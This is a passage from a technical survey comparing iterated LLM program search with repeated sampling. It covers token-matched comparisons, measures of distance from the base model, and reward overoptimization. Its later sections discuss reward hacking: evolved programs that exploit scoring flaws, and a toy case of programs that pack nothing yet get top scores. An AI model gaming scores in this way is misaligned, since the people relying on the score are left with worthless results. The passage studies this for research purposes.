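The hot-gas run is roughly logarithmic overall, except for a 60-generation plateau followed by a jump. The early-universe run falls between a square root and a logarithm, and a power law with an exponent of about 0.38 fits it well. The radio run, which recovers data hidden by interference, levelled off much faster than any of these curves. No single form fits all three runs, although they come from the same system. OpenEvolve also levels off faster than a logarithm, making 97% to 99% of its gains in the first quarter of a run, compared with about 70% for a logarithm over 100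 iterations.

Few papers appear to fit a formula to such curves. Most show a plot or a few summary figures, often too little to distinguish one formula from another. For example, *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports an average reward of 66.6 with 45 model calls and 143.6 with 200. A straight line, a logarithm and a power law can all fit both points exactly, but for 1,000 calls they predict rewards of about 541, 227 and 329, respectively.

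Averages can also hide the shape of individual runs. A single run's best-so-far curve is always a staircase, because the best score stays the same until a better program appears. If the jumps come at different times in different runs, their average is smooth. Bhandari and colleagues averaged their curve over many tasks, so its steady rise doesn't mean the search improved steadily on any one task.

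### Why the units of the score matter

The score's units can change the apparent shape of a curve. The transaction scheduler's score is one million divided by one more than the total running time. Cutting that time from 227 to 217 adds about 200 points, while cutting it from 57 to 47 adds about 3,600. By contrast, when a score has a ceiling, equally hard improvements add less and less as the score approaches it.

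Suppose the warehouse manager measures how many more boxes a program uses than the theoretical minimum, and programs with half the excess are always 1,000 times rarer under the base model. Cutting the excess from 4% to 2% then takes 6.9 nats of selection pressure, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. A search that added the same pressure in every round would therefore save fewer boxes each time, and its curve would flatten.

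The early-universe run shows how much the choice of scale can matter. From generation 100 to about 600, its correlation rose from 0.82 to about 0.88, or 0.012 per hundred generations. From there to generation 1,144, it rose by only 0.008 per hundred, so progress seems to have slowed by a third. For the radio task, Li and colleagues also measure error as 1 minus the squared correlation. On that scale, the early-universe error fell at a nearly steady rate, by about 7% per hundred generations in the first period and 8% in the second. Neither scale shows how rare the programs were under the base model.

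*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) normalises scores to compare progress across tasks, but this doesn't show rarity either. The planning results show that score and usefulness can be only loosely related. In the satellite domain, the training score rose by only 0.009, yet the evolved program solved 16 of 30 test problems, compared with 5 for a simple baseline. In an elevator domain, the score rose by 0.484, and the program solved 4 test problems instead of 3.

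Rescaling the scores doesn't change when new bests appear, as long as the order of the scores stays the same. If every candidate were an independent draw, the best one would be equally likely to appear anywhere in the run. In all four MadEvolve runs, the best candidate appeared in the last 6.5% of the run, which would happen by chance about once in 60,000 times. But the runs had irregular lengths, from 233 to 1,165 generations, and this pattern would be weaker evidence against independent draws if the researchers tended to stop soon after a success.

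Other runs look more like independent draws. Six of the seven planning searches found their best program in the second half, which would happen about 7% of the time with independent draws. On engineering tasks, OpenEvolve found about six new bests per run, close to the four to six that 100 to 1,000 independent draws would produce after the first draw. This count doesn't measure the size of each improvement, so a search that built on its best programs could still have made larger improvements.

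## Iterated search against repeated sampling at equal cost

The long runs in the previous section show that iterated search can keep finding better programs for a while. They don't show what the model would have achieved with the same resources by writing each program from scratch. To find out, researchers have to give both methods the same budget, and the result depends on what they count toward it.

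### Candidates, calls, tokens, money and time

A revision takes more compute than a fresh sample, so counting candidates, though the easiest measure, doesn't give an equal comparison. The prompt for a fresh sample contains only the task description, while the prompt for a revision also includes the program to be revised and often several others. These programs tend to grow during a run, so the difference in compute usually increases.

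In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared the token use of repeated sampling and evolutionary search with GPT-5 mini. A fresh sample took 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, counting input and output. A candidate in an evolutionary search took 16,000 to 39,000, about six times as many on average. Evolutionary methods also differed from each other by up to 1.9 times on the same task. Giving both approaches the same number of model calls doesn't equalize their token use, because one call in an evolutionary search used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call.

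Providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens that it reads. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* gave every search 600,000 tokens per problem. At list prices, best-of-n cost $6.11 per problem on one set of ten problems, while a method that kept revising one program cost $4.15. Best-of-n presumably cost more because it uses a larger share of its tokens for writing. Equal token budgets can therefore favour sampling more than equal dollar budgets would. The sixfold difference in tokens would probably be smaller in dollars.

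Fresh samples have an advantage in elapsed time because they can all run at once, while each round of revisions has to wait for the previous one. If testing a candidate uses many more resources than writing it, the number of tests may be the only limit that matters.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had $20 per problem, the same task prompt and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The simpler methods were independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs per round. From the second round on, it is shown three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, along with their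 scores. After ten rounds, the process starts again from scratch.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential method did on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods found the same bound. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

These results are stronger evidence against elaborate search systems than against iteration, because the sequential method is itself an iterated search. It beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. On the Heilbronn problem, the point-placing task from the previous section, it reached 0.0365, compared with 0.0334 for independent sampling and 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve. But it doesn't favour high-scoring programs when choosing examples, so cumulative selection for higher scores can't explain its advantage. The examples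 may help just by showing the model what a working program looks like.

Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of these comparisons. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. With its usual expert hints for circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs, but with a plainer prompt it did so in one of three. The same hints made both simple methods worse.

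Changing how a problem was formulated had a larger effect than changing the search method. In one problem, the goal is to find the lowest bound in an uncertainty inequality, which limits how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and all three methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues next let the programs build functions from eight terms instead of four, and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. They had all reached the limit of the old formulation, so comparing their final scores couldn't have shown which one searched better.

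In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, the sequential method matched or beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, six times. Independent sampling did so twice.

### Six hundred runs priced in tokens

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, for 600 runs in all. They also drew 8,000 independent samples for each task. They compared the best scores each approach could reach with the same number of tokens, up to the 28 to 48 million that the samples covered. They excluded programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, including a transaction schedule that had seemed to give evolution a fivefold lead.

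With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method, including one on which it fell slightly behind. On the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models on some of the tasks. The table gives evolution's lead at equal token cost, with the range across the three methods:

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
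|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Data transfers | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transactions | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| Model servers | 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

The first two columns suggest that evolution's advantage over repeated sampling depends on the task, and the third shows that it also depends on the model. On the three computing tasks, evolution's lead averaged about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

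With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens, with the flawed programs excluded from both comparisons. That difference is too small to support the paper's claim that much of evolution's usual advantage is an artefact of counting candidates instead of tokens. Matching tokens gave sampling about six times as many attempts, but this changed little because best-of-n's selection pressure grows slowly with the number of draws. A sixfold increase in draws raises the limit on that pressure by at most ln 6, or 1.8 nats.

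The token limit also favours sampling. By the end, doubling the number of samples improved the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on data transfers. Evolution was still improving, and the comparison had used only about a fifth of evolution's logged tokens, so evolution's lead would probably grow with a larger budget. If each doubling kept adding 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem, sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or over 30,000 times as many samples, to close a 23% gap.

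Percentages can also be misleading. AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record for packing 26 circles by less than 0.1%, so a 4% lead on that task may represent a lot of selection pressure. A tie may mean only that both methods reached the same plateau.

### Revising one program at a time

Prompts in evolutionary search are long partly because they contain several earlier programs. A search that shows the model only one or two programs can test more candidates for the same number of tokens. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* compares several such methods on 40 programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its "independent refinement" takes up to six turns to write a program and revise it using test results, then starts again from the task description. Sequential refinement keeps revising in a single chain without restarting.

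| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1,429 |
| Best-of-n | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent refinement tested just over half as many programs as best-of-n but scored over 130 points higher. The researchers' adaptation of ShinkaEvolve did no better than best-of-n. The cost of its candidates only partly explains this. In another set of runs, ShinkaEvolve had twice as many tokens as FlashEvolve and tested more programs, yet scored 108 points lower.

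The advantage of refinement is less certain on other problems and models. FlashEvolve beat best-of-n by 260 points on the ten problems used to develop it, but by only 67 on the other 30, a lead that chance could explain. Its leads on two other collections of problems were also too small to be conclusive. With GPT-5.2, independent refinement beat best-of-n by 78 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five searches finished within 42 points of each other.

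Refinement also shows the model which tests failed and the error messages, information that best-of-n never uses. When this feedback was reduced to a total score and a count of valid test cases, independent refinement fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next turn, down from 52%. Final scores fell by 13 to 42 points across the versions with reduced feedback, but none of these drops was statistically clear. Some of refinement's advantage over best-of-n may therefore come from better information as well as cumulative selection.

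*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* reduces the search to plain hill climbing. In each round, the model generates 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far. The search keeps no archive, and the model receives no error messages. Repeated sampling, the comparison method, always edits the original program. Both methods use the same number of model completions.

Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing. Its best run set a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 edits, in under five hours on eight GPUs. Hill Sampling also found the best result on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the largest overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement can be. Repeated sampling did well on average on that problem. Each method had only three runs.

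On a third problem, about the sums and differences of finite sets of integers, the methods did not differ significantly. All of them reached the same best score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. The starting program searched only among integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. A separate run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about sparse sets reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. As in the uncertainty problem, the setup probably limited every method.

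Iterated search and repeated sampling can use different numbers of tokens even when they generate the same number of completions. The difference is probably much smaller than the sixfold gap for evolutionary search, because both methods show the model one program at a time. It would grow if the best program became much longer than the original.

### How often an edit has to succeed

A rough calculation shows when an edit is worth its higher price. Suppose the best program so far is as good as the best of m fresh samples. The next fresh sample will beat it with probability 1/(m + 1), as for any record among independent draws. Suppose an edit beats it with probability p and costs c times as much as a fresh sample. Then editing finds improvements more cheaply when

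p/c > 1/(m + 1), or equivalently m + 1 > c/p.

If an edit takes six times as much compute as a fresh sample and succeeds one time in ten, editing becomes the better choice once the program is as good as the best of about 60 samples. With a success rate of one in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 600 samples. Once the program is as good as the best of 8,000 samples, editing is the better choice if it succeeds more than once in about 1,300 attempts. So even if edits rarely succeed late in a run, fresh samples may do worse. The calculation ignores the size of each improvement, which matters when the score is close to its maximum.

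Few papers report how often an edit scores higher than its parent. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate in a search for better prompts, with 12 edits per step. In classifying the sentiment of short texts, the rate was 92% at the second step but only 8% to 17% by the fourth or fifth. On difficult science questions, it also depended on the model following the prompt. At the second step it averaged 71% for the strongest models, 50% for a middle group and 21% for the smallest, and by the fourth or fifth step it was between zero and 17% in every group.

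Acharya and colleagues suggest that iteration is worthwhile when this rate is well above 1/k, where k is the number of edits tried per parent, because each parent should then produce more than one improvement on average. With three edits per parent, the threshold is one in three, and the smallest models were already below it at the second step. The rates come from one run per setting, and some edits may have scored higher than their parents on the validation questions only by chance.

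The comparison with best-of-n didn't give both methods the same number of tokens. On the science questions, the main iterated search used 12 to 41 times as many tokens as best-of-n, depending on n, and finished 1.3 percentage points ahead of best-of-10, which is within the noise. The difference was larger on a task of writing instructions for a model that grades answers. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.555 for the original instructions, 0.48 to 0.55 for best-of-n and 0.61 to 0.67 for the iterated searches. But this version of best-of-n discarded the original instructions and drew at most 15 alternatives. If it had kept the original instructions as a candidate, its final choice couldn't have scored below them on the validation examples.

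*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that iteration's lead over repeated sampling grows over five rounds. The system writes a "skill", a short set of instructions for solving a problem, and revises it after each attempt. On a programming benchmark, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 73.7% after five rounds, compared with 69.7% for five independent attempts. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 91.4%, compared with 88.6%. However, each round also includes a call to a model that the researchers trained to write and revise the skill, so iteration used more compute than sampling for the same number of rounds. Five rounds are also too few to show whether the lead would keep growing.

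### Why the studies disagree

Some of the differences in results come from the tasks, and the studies partly agree on which tasks favor iteration. Gideoni and colleagues and Oved and colleagues both found that iteration helped on the Heilbronn problem, and Oved and colleagues found this with both models they tried on it. They think the problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps making it better. Iteration had no clear advantage on the sums and differences of sets, either in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments or in the Hill Sampling experiments.

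Which method works better can depend on the model, even when the task and budget stay the same. *CUDABeaver* (2026) gave seven models five calls each to debug code for graphics processors. Four did better when they repaired their code repeatedly, by up to 9.9 percentage points (Qwen3.6-Plus). Two did better with independent attempts, by up to 5.6 points (GPT-5.4), and one did about equally well either way. A model's skill at repairing programs may differ from its skill at writing them from scratch.

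Revision also needs reliable feedback. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own answers and tries again, did worse than repeated sampling using the same number of tokens. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. If a model's criticism is wrong, a revision can make a good answer worse, and without a reliable score the search may not detect this.

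The size of the budget matters because sampling gains most from its first few draws, while revision needs several rounds to build on its gains. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), single-iteration sampling fell further behind runs of 10 to 20 iterations as the total budget grew. Small experiments may be inconclusive. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compared best-of-3 with iterative revision on three tasks and gave each method the same amount of training to test its proposals. Revision led by 5 and 27 percentage points on two tasks and tied on the third, but with ten runs per method, even the 27-point lead could have been chance.

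Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what the studies hold equal. Comparing methods at the same number of candidates favours a search with long prompts, while comparing them at the same elapsed time favours one that can run in parallel. The baseline also varies, because "repeated sampling" means writing new programs in some studies and editing a fixed starting program in others. If that starting program is already good, the baseline benefits from work done before the comparison began.

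## Measuring how far a search has moved from its base model

Final scores show which search did better, but not how unlikely its winning program was under the base model. For best-of-n, that is fairly easy to work out, because every candidate comes from the same distribution. If no two answers tie, Beirami and colleagues show that the search returns answer y with probability

q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

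where F(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score lower. They also estimate the divergence from just n and the base model's probability ε of giving the chosen answer. When n is much smaller than 1/ε, the estimate is close to the usual formula. When n is much larger, it levels off near ln(1/ε).

In iterated search, the distribution of candidates changes whenever the search keeps a new program. To find the probability of the final program, we would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of programs that could lead to it, and each of those depends on the scores of all the rivals along the way. The per-round limit derived earlier avoids this sum, but it gives only a maximum distance, measured from revision without selection rather than from a first answer.

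### Three distances for one program

Suppose the warehouse manager's ideal program has ten useful features, and the score counts them. When the base model writes a program from scratch, it includes each feature 1% of the time, independently of the others. When it revises a program, it adds each missing feature with probability 2% and drops each existing one with probability 8%. Hill climbing from a program with no features then needs at most about 270 revisions on average to collect all ten. If the search always ends with this program, its distance from a reference point is ln(1/p), where p is the program's probability there:

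| Reference point | Probability of the final program | Distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model answering once | 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ | 46 |
| Base model revising many times without selection | 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| Base model shown the final parent, with nine features | 0.02 × 0.92⁹ ≈ 1/106 | 4.7 |

The 0.2 in the middle row is the share of the time each feature is present after many unselected revisions, 2/(2 + 8). At 46 nats from the base model, this program would never have been found by testing the model's ordinary answers. Selection added 16 nats to the effect of revision alone. The 4.7 nats mean only that the last step was unremarkable.

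The distances don't always come in this order. A short, obvious program may be common as a first answer but rare after a hundred revisions, if each revision tends to add code.

Unselected revision also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models revise small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid revision. In 87% of the 150 chains in their main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs. Chains averaged 269 different programs when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 44 when it asked for a program that had been "slightly restructured". If the chains stay within a small region, almost any program outside it will seem far away. The programs were written in a tiny language for controlling agents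 on a grid, so chains in an ordinary programming language may behave differently.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to take steps that are likely individually but unlikely together. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after training on tasks with many steps. On a set of command-line tasks, the negative log-probability of each action under the base model averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. Over whole successful runs, however, the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228 for the trained model's runs and 26 for the base model's. These totals include the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The base model also succeeded on some tasks, so the 228 reflects how unlikely it was to produce those particular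 runs, not how unlikely it was to succeed.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

When researchers train a language model, they can calculate any answer's probability under both the trained model q and the base model p. They usually draw M answers from the trained model and average the log-ratio:

KL ≈ (1/M) · Σ ln( q(y)/p(y) ).

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. At each token, their alternative uses the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions instead of the log-ratio for the sampled token. They tested it on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, both methods averaged 6.76 nats, but the new one reduced the standard deviation from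 0.16 to 0.11. A widely used estimator that can't be negative averaged 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54.

Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that their method never increases the variance. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. Making each token's term less variable doesn't always make the sum less variable, because the original terms may have partly cancelled each other out. In their own experiments, though, the method reduced the variance for every pair of models they tried.

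All these estimators need q(y), which an iterated search doesn't provide. We can't estimate it by counting results if every run returns a different program. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without further assumptions, N samples from the base model cannot guarantee a divergence above ln N, even if we knew the search's distribution completely. A million samples could therefore establish a divergence of at most 13.8 nats.

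The base model's log-probabilities offer a way around this limit. For any other distribution r whose probabilities we can calculate,

KL(q‖p) ≥ average of ln( r(y)/p(y) ) over the search's results.

For example, r could be the same model with a winning program from a separate run in its prompt. If this prompt raises the log-probability of new winners by an average of 60 nats, the search is at least 60 nats from the base model. But this distance is measured on the programs' text, so part of it may come from coding style.

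*SMCEvolve* (2026) accepts or rejects each proposal at random so that the population approaches a chosen target distribution. If the population reaches that target, the target's formula gives q(y) up to a constant. Computing that constant may still require averaging over the base model's rare, high-scoring answers.

### Many wordings of one program

The log-probability of a single program is easy to calculate if the base model's token probabilities are available:

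ln(1/p(y)) = Σ ln(1/p(token | request and earlier tokens)).

This equals the KL divergence only for a search that always returns exactly that text. Otherwise it also includes the ordinary variety in the model's answers. Suppose a program has 20 variable names, and the model chooses each from ten equally likely options. There are then 10²⁰ ways to write the same program, so the log-probability of each version is 46 nats lower than that of all the versions combined. Comparing the evolved program with the model's ordinary first answers removes some of this distortion, because those answers also have many possible wordings, but only if they are similar to the program in length and style.

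*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in searches on mathematical problems, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one. At 0.3 nats per token, making a 900-token program a third longer adds 90 nats, even if the extra code does nothing.

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens before taking the exponential. *SAGE* (2026) uses it to look for new kinds of solutions to two geometry problems, assuming that such solutions will have unusually high perplexity under the base model. But a model can move far from its base model and still give answers with low perplexity. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that reinforcement learning led models to give more answers with low perplexity under the base model. A model that always gave the base model's most likely answer would also have low perplexity,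 but if the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving that answer, the two models would be 13.8 nats apart.

A per-token average can also obscure a few choices that have a large effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, worked with a small Qwen model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They generated answers with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only 4% of the tokens but achieved 90.5% of the improvement. If each replacement lowered the answer's log-probability under the base model by three nats and the other tokens had no effect, the average change would be only 0.12 nats per token, but the total for a 1,000-token answer would be 120 nats.

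### How many fresh samples would match the score?

We can avoid the problem of wording by asking how many independent answers it would take, on average, to reach the search's final score s:

N(s) = 1 / P(a fresh answer scores at least s).

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) uses the same kind of reciprocal to measure the effective size of a search. The logarithm of this reciprocal, ln N(s), is the least selection pressure a search needs to reach score s every time. N(s) can mislead if the score has a loophole. If one fresh program in 50 gets a perfect score by packing no parcels, N(s) is at most 50 for every score, so even an ingenious packing program will look no rarer than one in 50.

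The count is also hard to measure when the sampling curve is nearly flat. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, for example, prompting alone gained little after the first few of its 64 draws. Even if we drew 8,000 fresh answers and none matched the evolved score, we could be 95% confident only that N(s) is above about 2,700, or 7.9 nats.

Going further means guessing the shape of the tail. Suppose one fresh answer in 100 scores above 20 and one in 1,000 scores above 30. Three common curves fit both facts exactly, but they give very different distances for higher scores:

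| Assumed tail | Distance to a score of 60 (nats) | Distance to a score of 200 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10.8 | 18 |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 46 |
| Normal | 17.1 | 133 |

Forecasts of success rates have a similar limitation. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem generally don't determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many problems there are. It illustrates this with records of 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 70B on each of 128 mathematics problems. Based on 16 attempts per problem, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to between 3.08% and 3.19%.

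Assuming a particular curve gives a single answer, but that answer may be wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to 64 attempts per problem predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, while the rate calculated from the full records is about 0.2%. Nearly all of these failures come from one problem, which had 13 correct solutions in 10,000 attempts. A sample of programs can mislead in the same way if most of the very high scores come from a rare kind of program that the sample doesn't contain.

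*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) improves such forecasts by giving harder problems more attempts. Its predictions were closer to the true rates than those of older methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. But the tests went only up to 1,000 attempts, or 6.9 nats, so they offer little support for estimating distances of 50 or 100 nats.

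### Embedding and behavioural distance

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two such lists a and b is

1 − (a · b)/(|a| · |b|).

For programs, we can instead run both on the same m inputs and count the share of outputs that differ:

d = (number of inputs with different outputs)/m.

In their study of 15 models, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts by their embeddings, formulas and packing rules by their outputs on fixed inputs, and travel routes by the links they shared.

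None of these distances measures how probable a program is. The faulty memory programs of Poudel and colleagues behaved very differently from the intended versions, but the mistake was easy to make. A rare and clever program may also give the same outputs as an ordinary one on every test input. Behaviour is more useful for grouping programs. If P(B) is the chance that a fresh answer behaves like the final program, ln(1/P(B)) measures how rare that behaviour is, regardless of how the program is written. The result still depends on which inputs researchers choose, because a larger set may reveal differences that a smaller one missed.

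### What researchers have measured in evolved programs

No one appears to have published measurements of how likely the base model is to write an evolved program when given only the original request. The closest evidence comes from Pelleriti and colleagues, who recorded 121 searches of 100 iterations each. At 36 points where a search had found a new best program, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but their text almost never matched the original program's. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

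The distance here is measured from the model when it is shown the final parent and the rest of its prompt. New attempts rarely match the original programs exactly, mostly because there are many ways to write a program. They also score lower, as expected, because the originals were chosen for setting a record. To find the distance, we would need to know how often a new attempt equals or beats the record, and ten attempts are too few to measure rates far below one in ten.

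The same records suggest that evolved programs may have gone through fewer rounds of selection than the length of a run implies. On mathematical problems, the final program was typically only six revisions away from the starting one. If the 100 proposals were divided equally among six rounds of hill climbing, the per-round limit would allow about 11 nats, compared with 3.6 for 100 parallel samples. This comparison is rough because these systems don't divide their proposals equally. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

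### An experiment that would measure the distance

Researchers could measure all three distances with an open-weight model that writes programs directly, without reasoning first. If the model reasoned first, the probability of a program would be a sum over every line of reasoning that could produce it. On a packing task, they could run 50 searches of 100 rounds with ten revisions per round, and another 50 that keep a random revision each round. They would also need about 100,000 fresh answers to the original request. Two programs would count as the same if they packed a large, fixed collection of parcel lists the same way.

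Most winning programs would probably never appear among the fresh answers. Importance sampling could estimate their probability by drawing from a distribution r that produces them more often, such as the model shown the winner and asked to rewrite it. With K rewrites,

P(B) ≈ (1/K) · Σ [1 if y behaves like the winner, otherwise 0] · p(y | request)/r(y).

This adds up the different wordings and corrects for how much more likely the new prompt makes each one. The main danger is that a few wordings with very large weights account for most of the total. If the sample misses them, the program will look rarer than it is. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that such ratios become highly variable for long texts, so the programs should be short. Re and colleagues' method can reduce the noise, but in their test on rare events it reduced variance by a median of only 12%.

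Researchers could use the fresh answers to check the estimate against a direct count for behaviours that occur between once in ten and once in 10,000 answers. They could then apply the same method to the winners of best-of-1,000 to see what distances a search limited to 5.9 nats produces. To find the distance from the final parent, they could show the model that parent several thousand times and count how often it produces the winning behaviour. The 50 unselected runs would show where revision leads without selection, although researchers could only put a minimum on the distance for a winner that never appeared among them. Repeating the measurements on the best programs at rounds 1, 10, 30 and 100 would show whether the distance from a first answer keeps growing after the score has levelled off.

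## What more selection does when the score is imperfect

A search can move hundreds of nats from its base model and still return what people want, as long as the score keeps tracking the intended value. When the score stops tracking that value, the search can overoptimize, meaning that further selection raises the score while the intended value stalls or falls.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because paying people to judge tens of thousands of answers per question would be very expensive. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They optimised against a small model's score either with best-of-n or with reinforcement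 learning, which adjusts the language model in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. They then used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constant α sets the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Best-of-n builds KL so slowly that if the gold score peaks at 100 draws, it takes about five million draws to do as badly as no selection. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

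Reinforcement learning resembles iterated search because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, far faster than with best-of-n. But the gold score rose and fell more slowly per nat of KL. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods behaved much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimise, because a model can also change in ways unrelated to the score.

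This weakens the argument that more selection pressure causes more harm. A hundred rounds of ten revisions can reach about 24 times as many nats as a thousand parallel samples, but that doesn't make the search 24 times as dangerous. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a short distance can also be enough for a bad result. If one fresh program in 100 cheats and gets the top score, a search that always returns a cheat has moved only 4.6 nats.

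### When selection helps, hurts or does both

Suppose 1% of the warehouse manager's fresh programs pack no parcels and get the top score. They are worth 0 to her. The other 99% are genuine, and their value rises evenly from 0 to 1 with their score. A sample of n programs contains no cheat with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n genuine programs is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The average value of best-of-n is therefore

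0.99ⁿ · n/(n + 1).

One draw gives a value of about 0.50. The value peaks at 0.82 with nine or ten draws, then falls to 0.36 with 100. With about 70 or more draws, the manager would do better to use the first program she gets.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that a rise followed by a fall in the true reward is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. But as Wahi summarises their analysis, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises, depending on the conditions. A score that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. If the tricks get middling scores and the best genuine answers outscore them, more draws can eventually raise the true reward again. Khalaf and colleagues also present HedgeTune,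 an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a selection method, which in the manager's case would be nine or ten draws.

Errors can also be unrelated to quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. Gao and colleagues show that selection then raises quality and error in proportion to their variances, so half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. The highest-scoring of a thousand draws is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the highest-scoring of a million is 3.4 above. Because more selection never lowers expected quality under this kind of error, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the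 training data but not beyond it.

When the error is heavy-tailed, selecting from more draws can reduce the gain in quality. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the best of two draws gains about 0.5 standard deviations in quality, the best of a thousand only 0.4, and the best of a million 0.04. In large samples, a few enormous errors determine which answer wins, so the winner's quality is close to average, though not below it. Selection does worse than a random pick only if the score favours bad answers, as the box count does when a program packs nothing. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors.

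### How much selection a trained scorer can support

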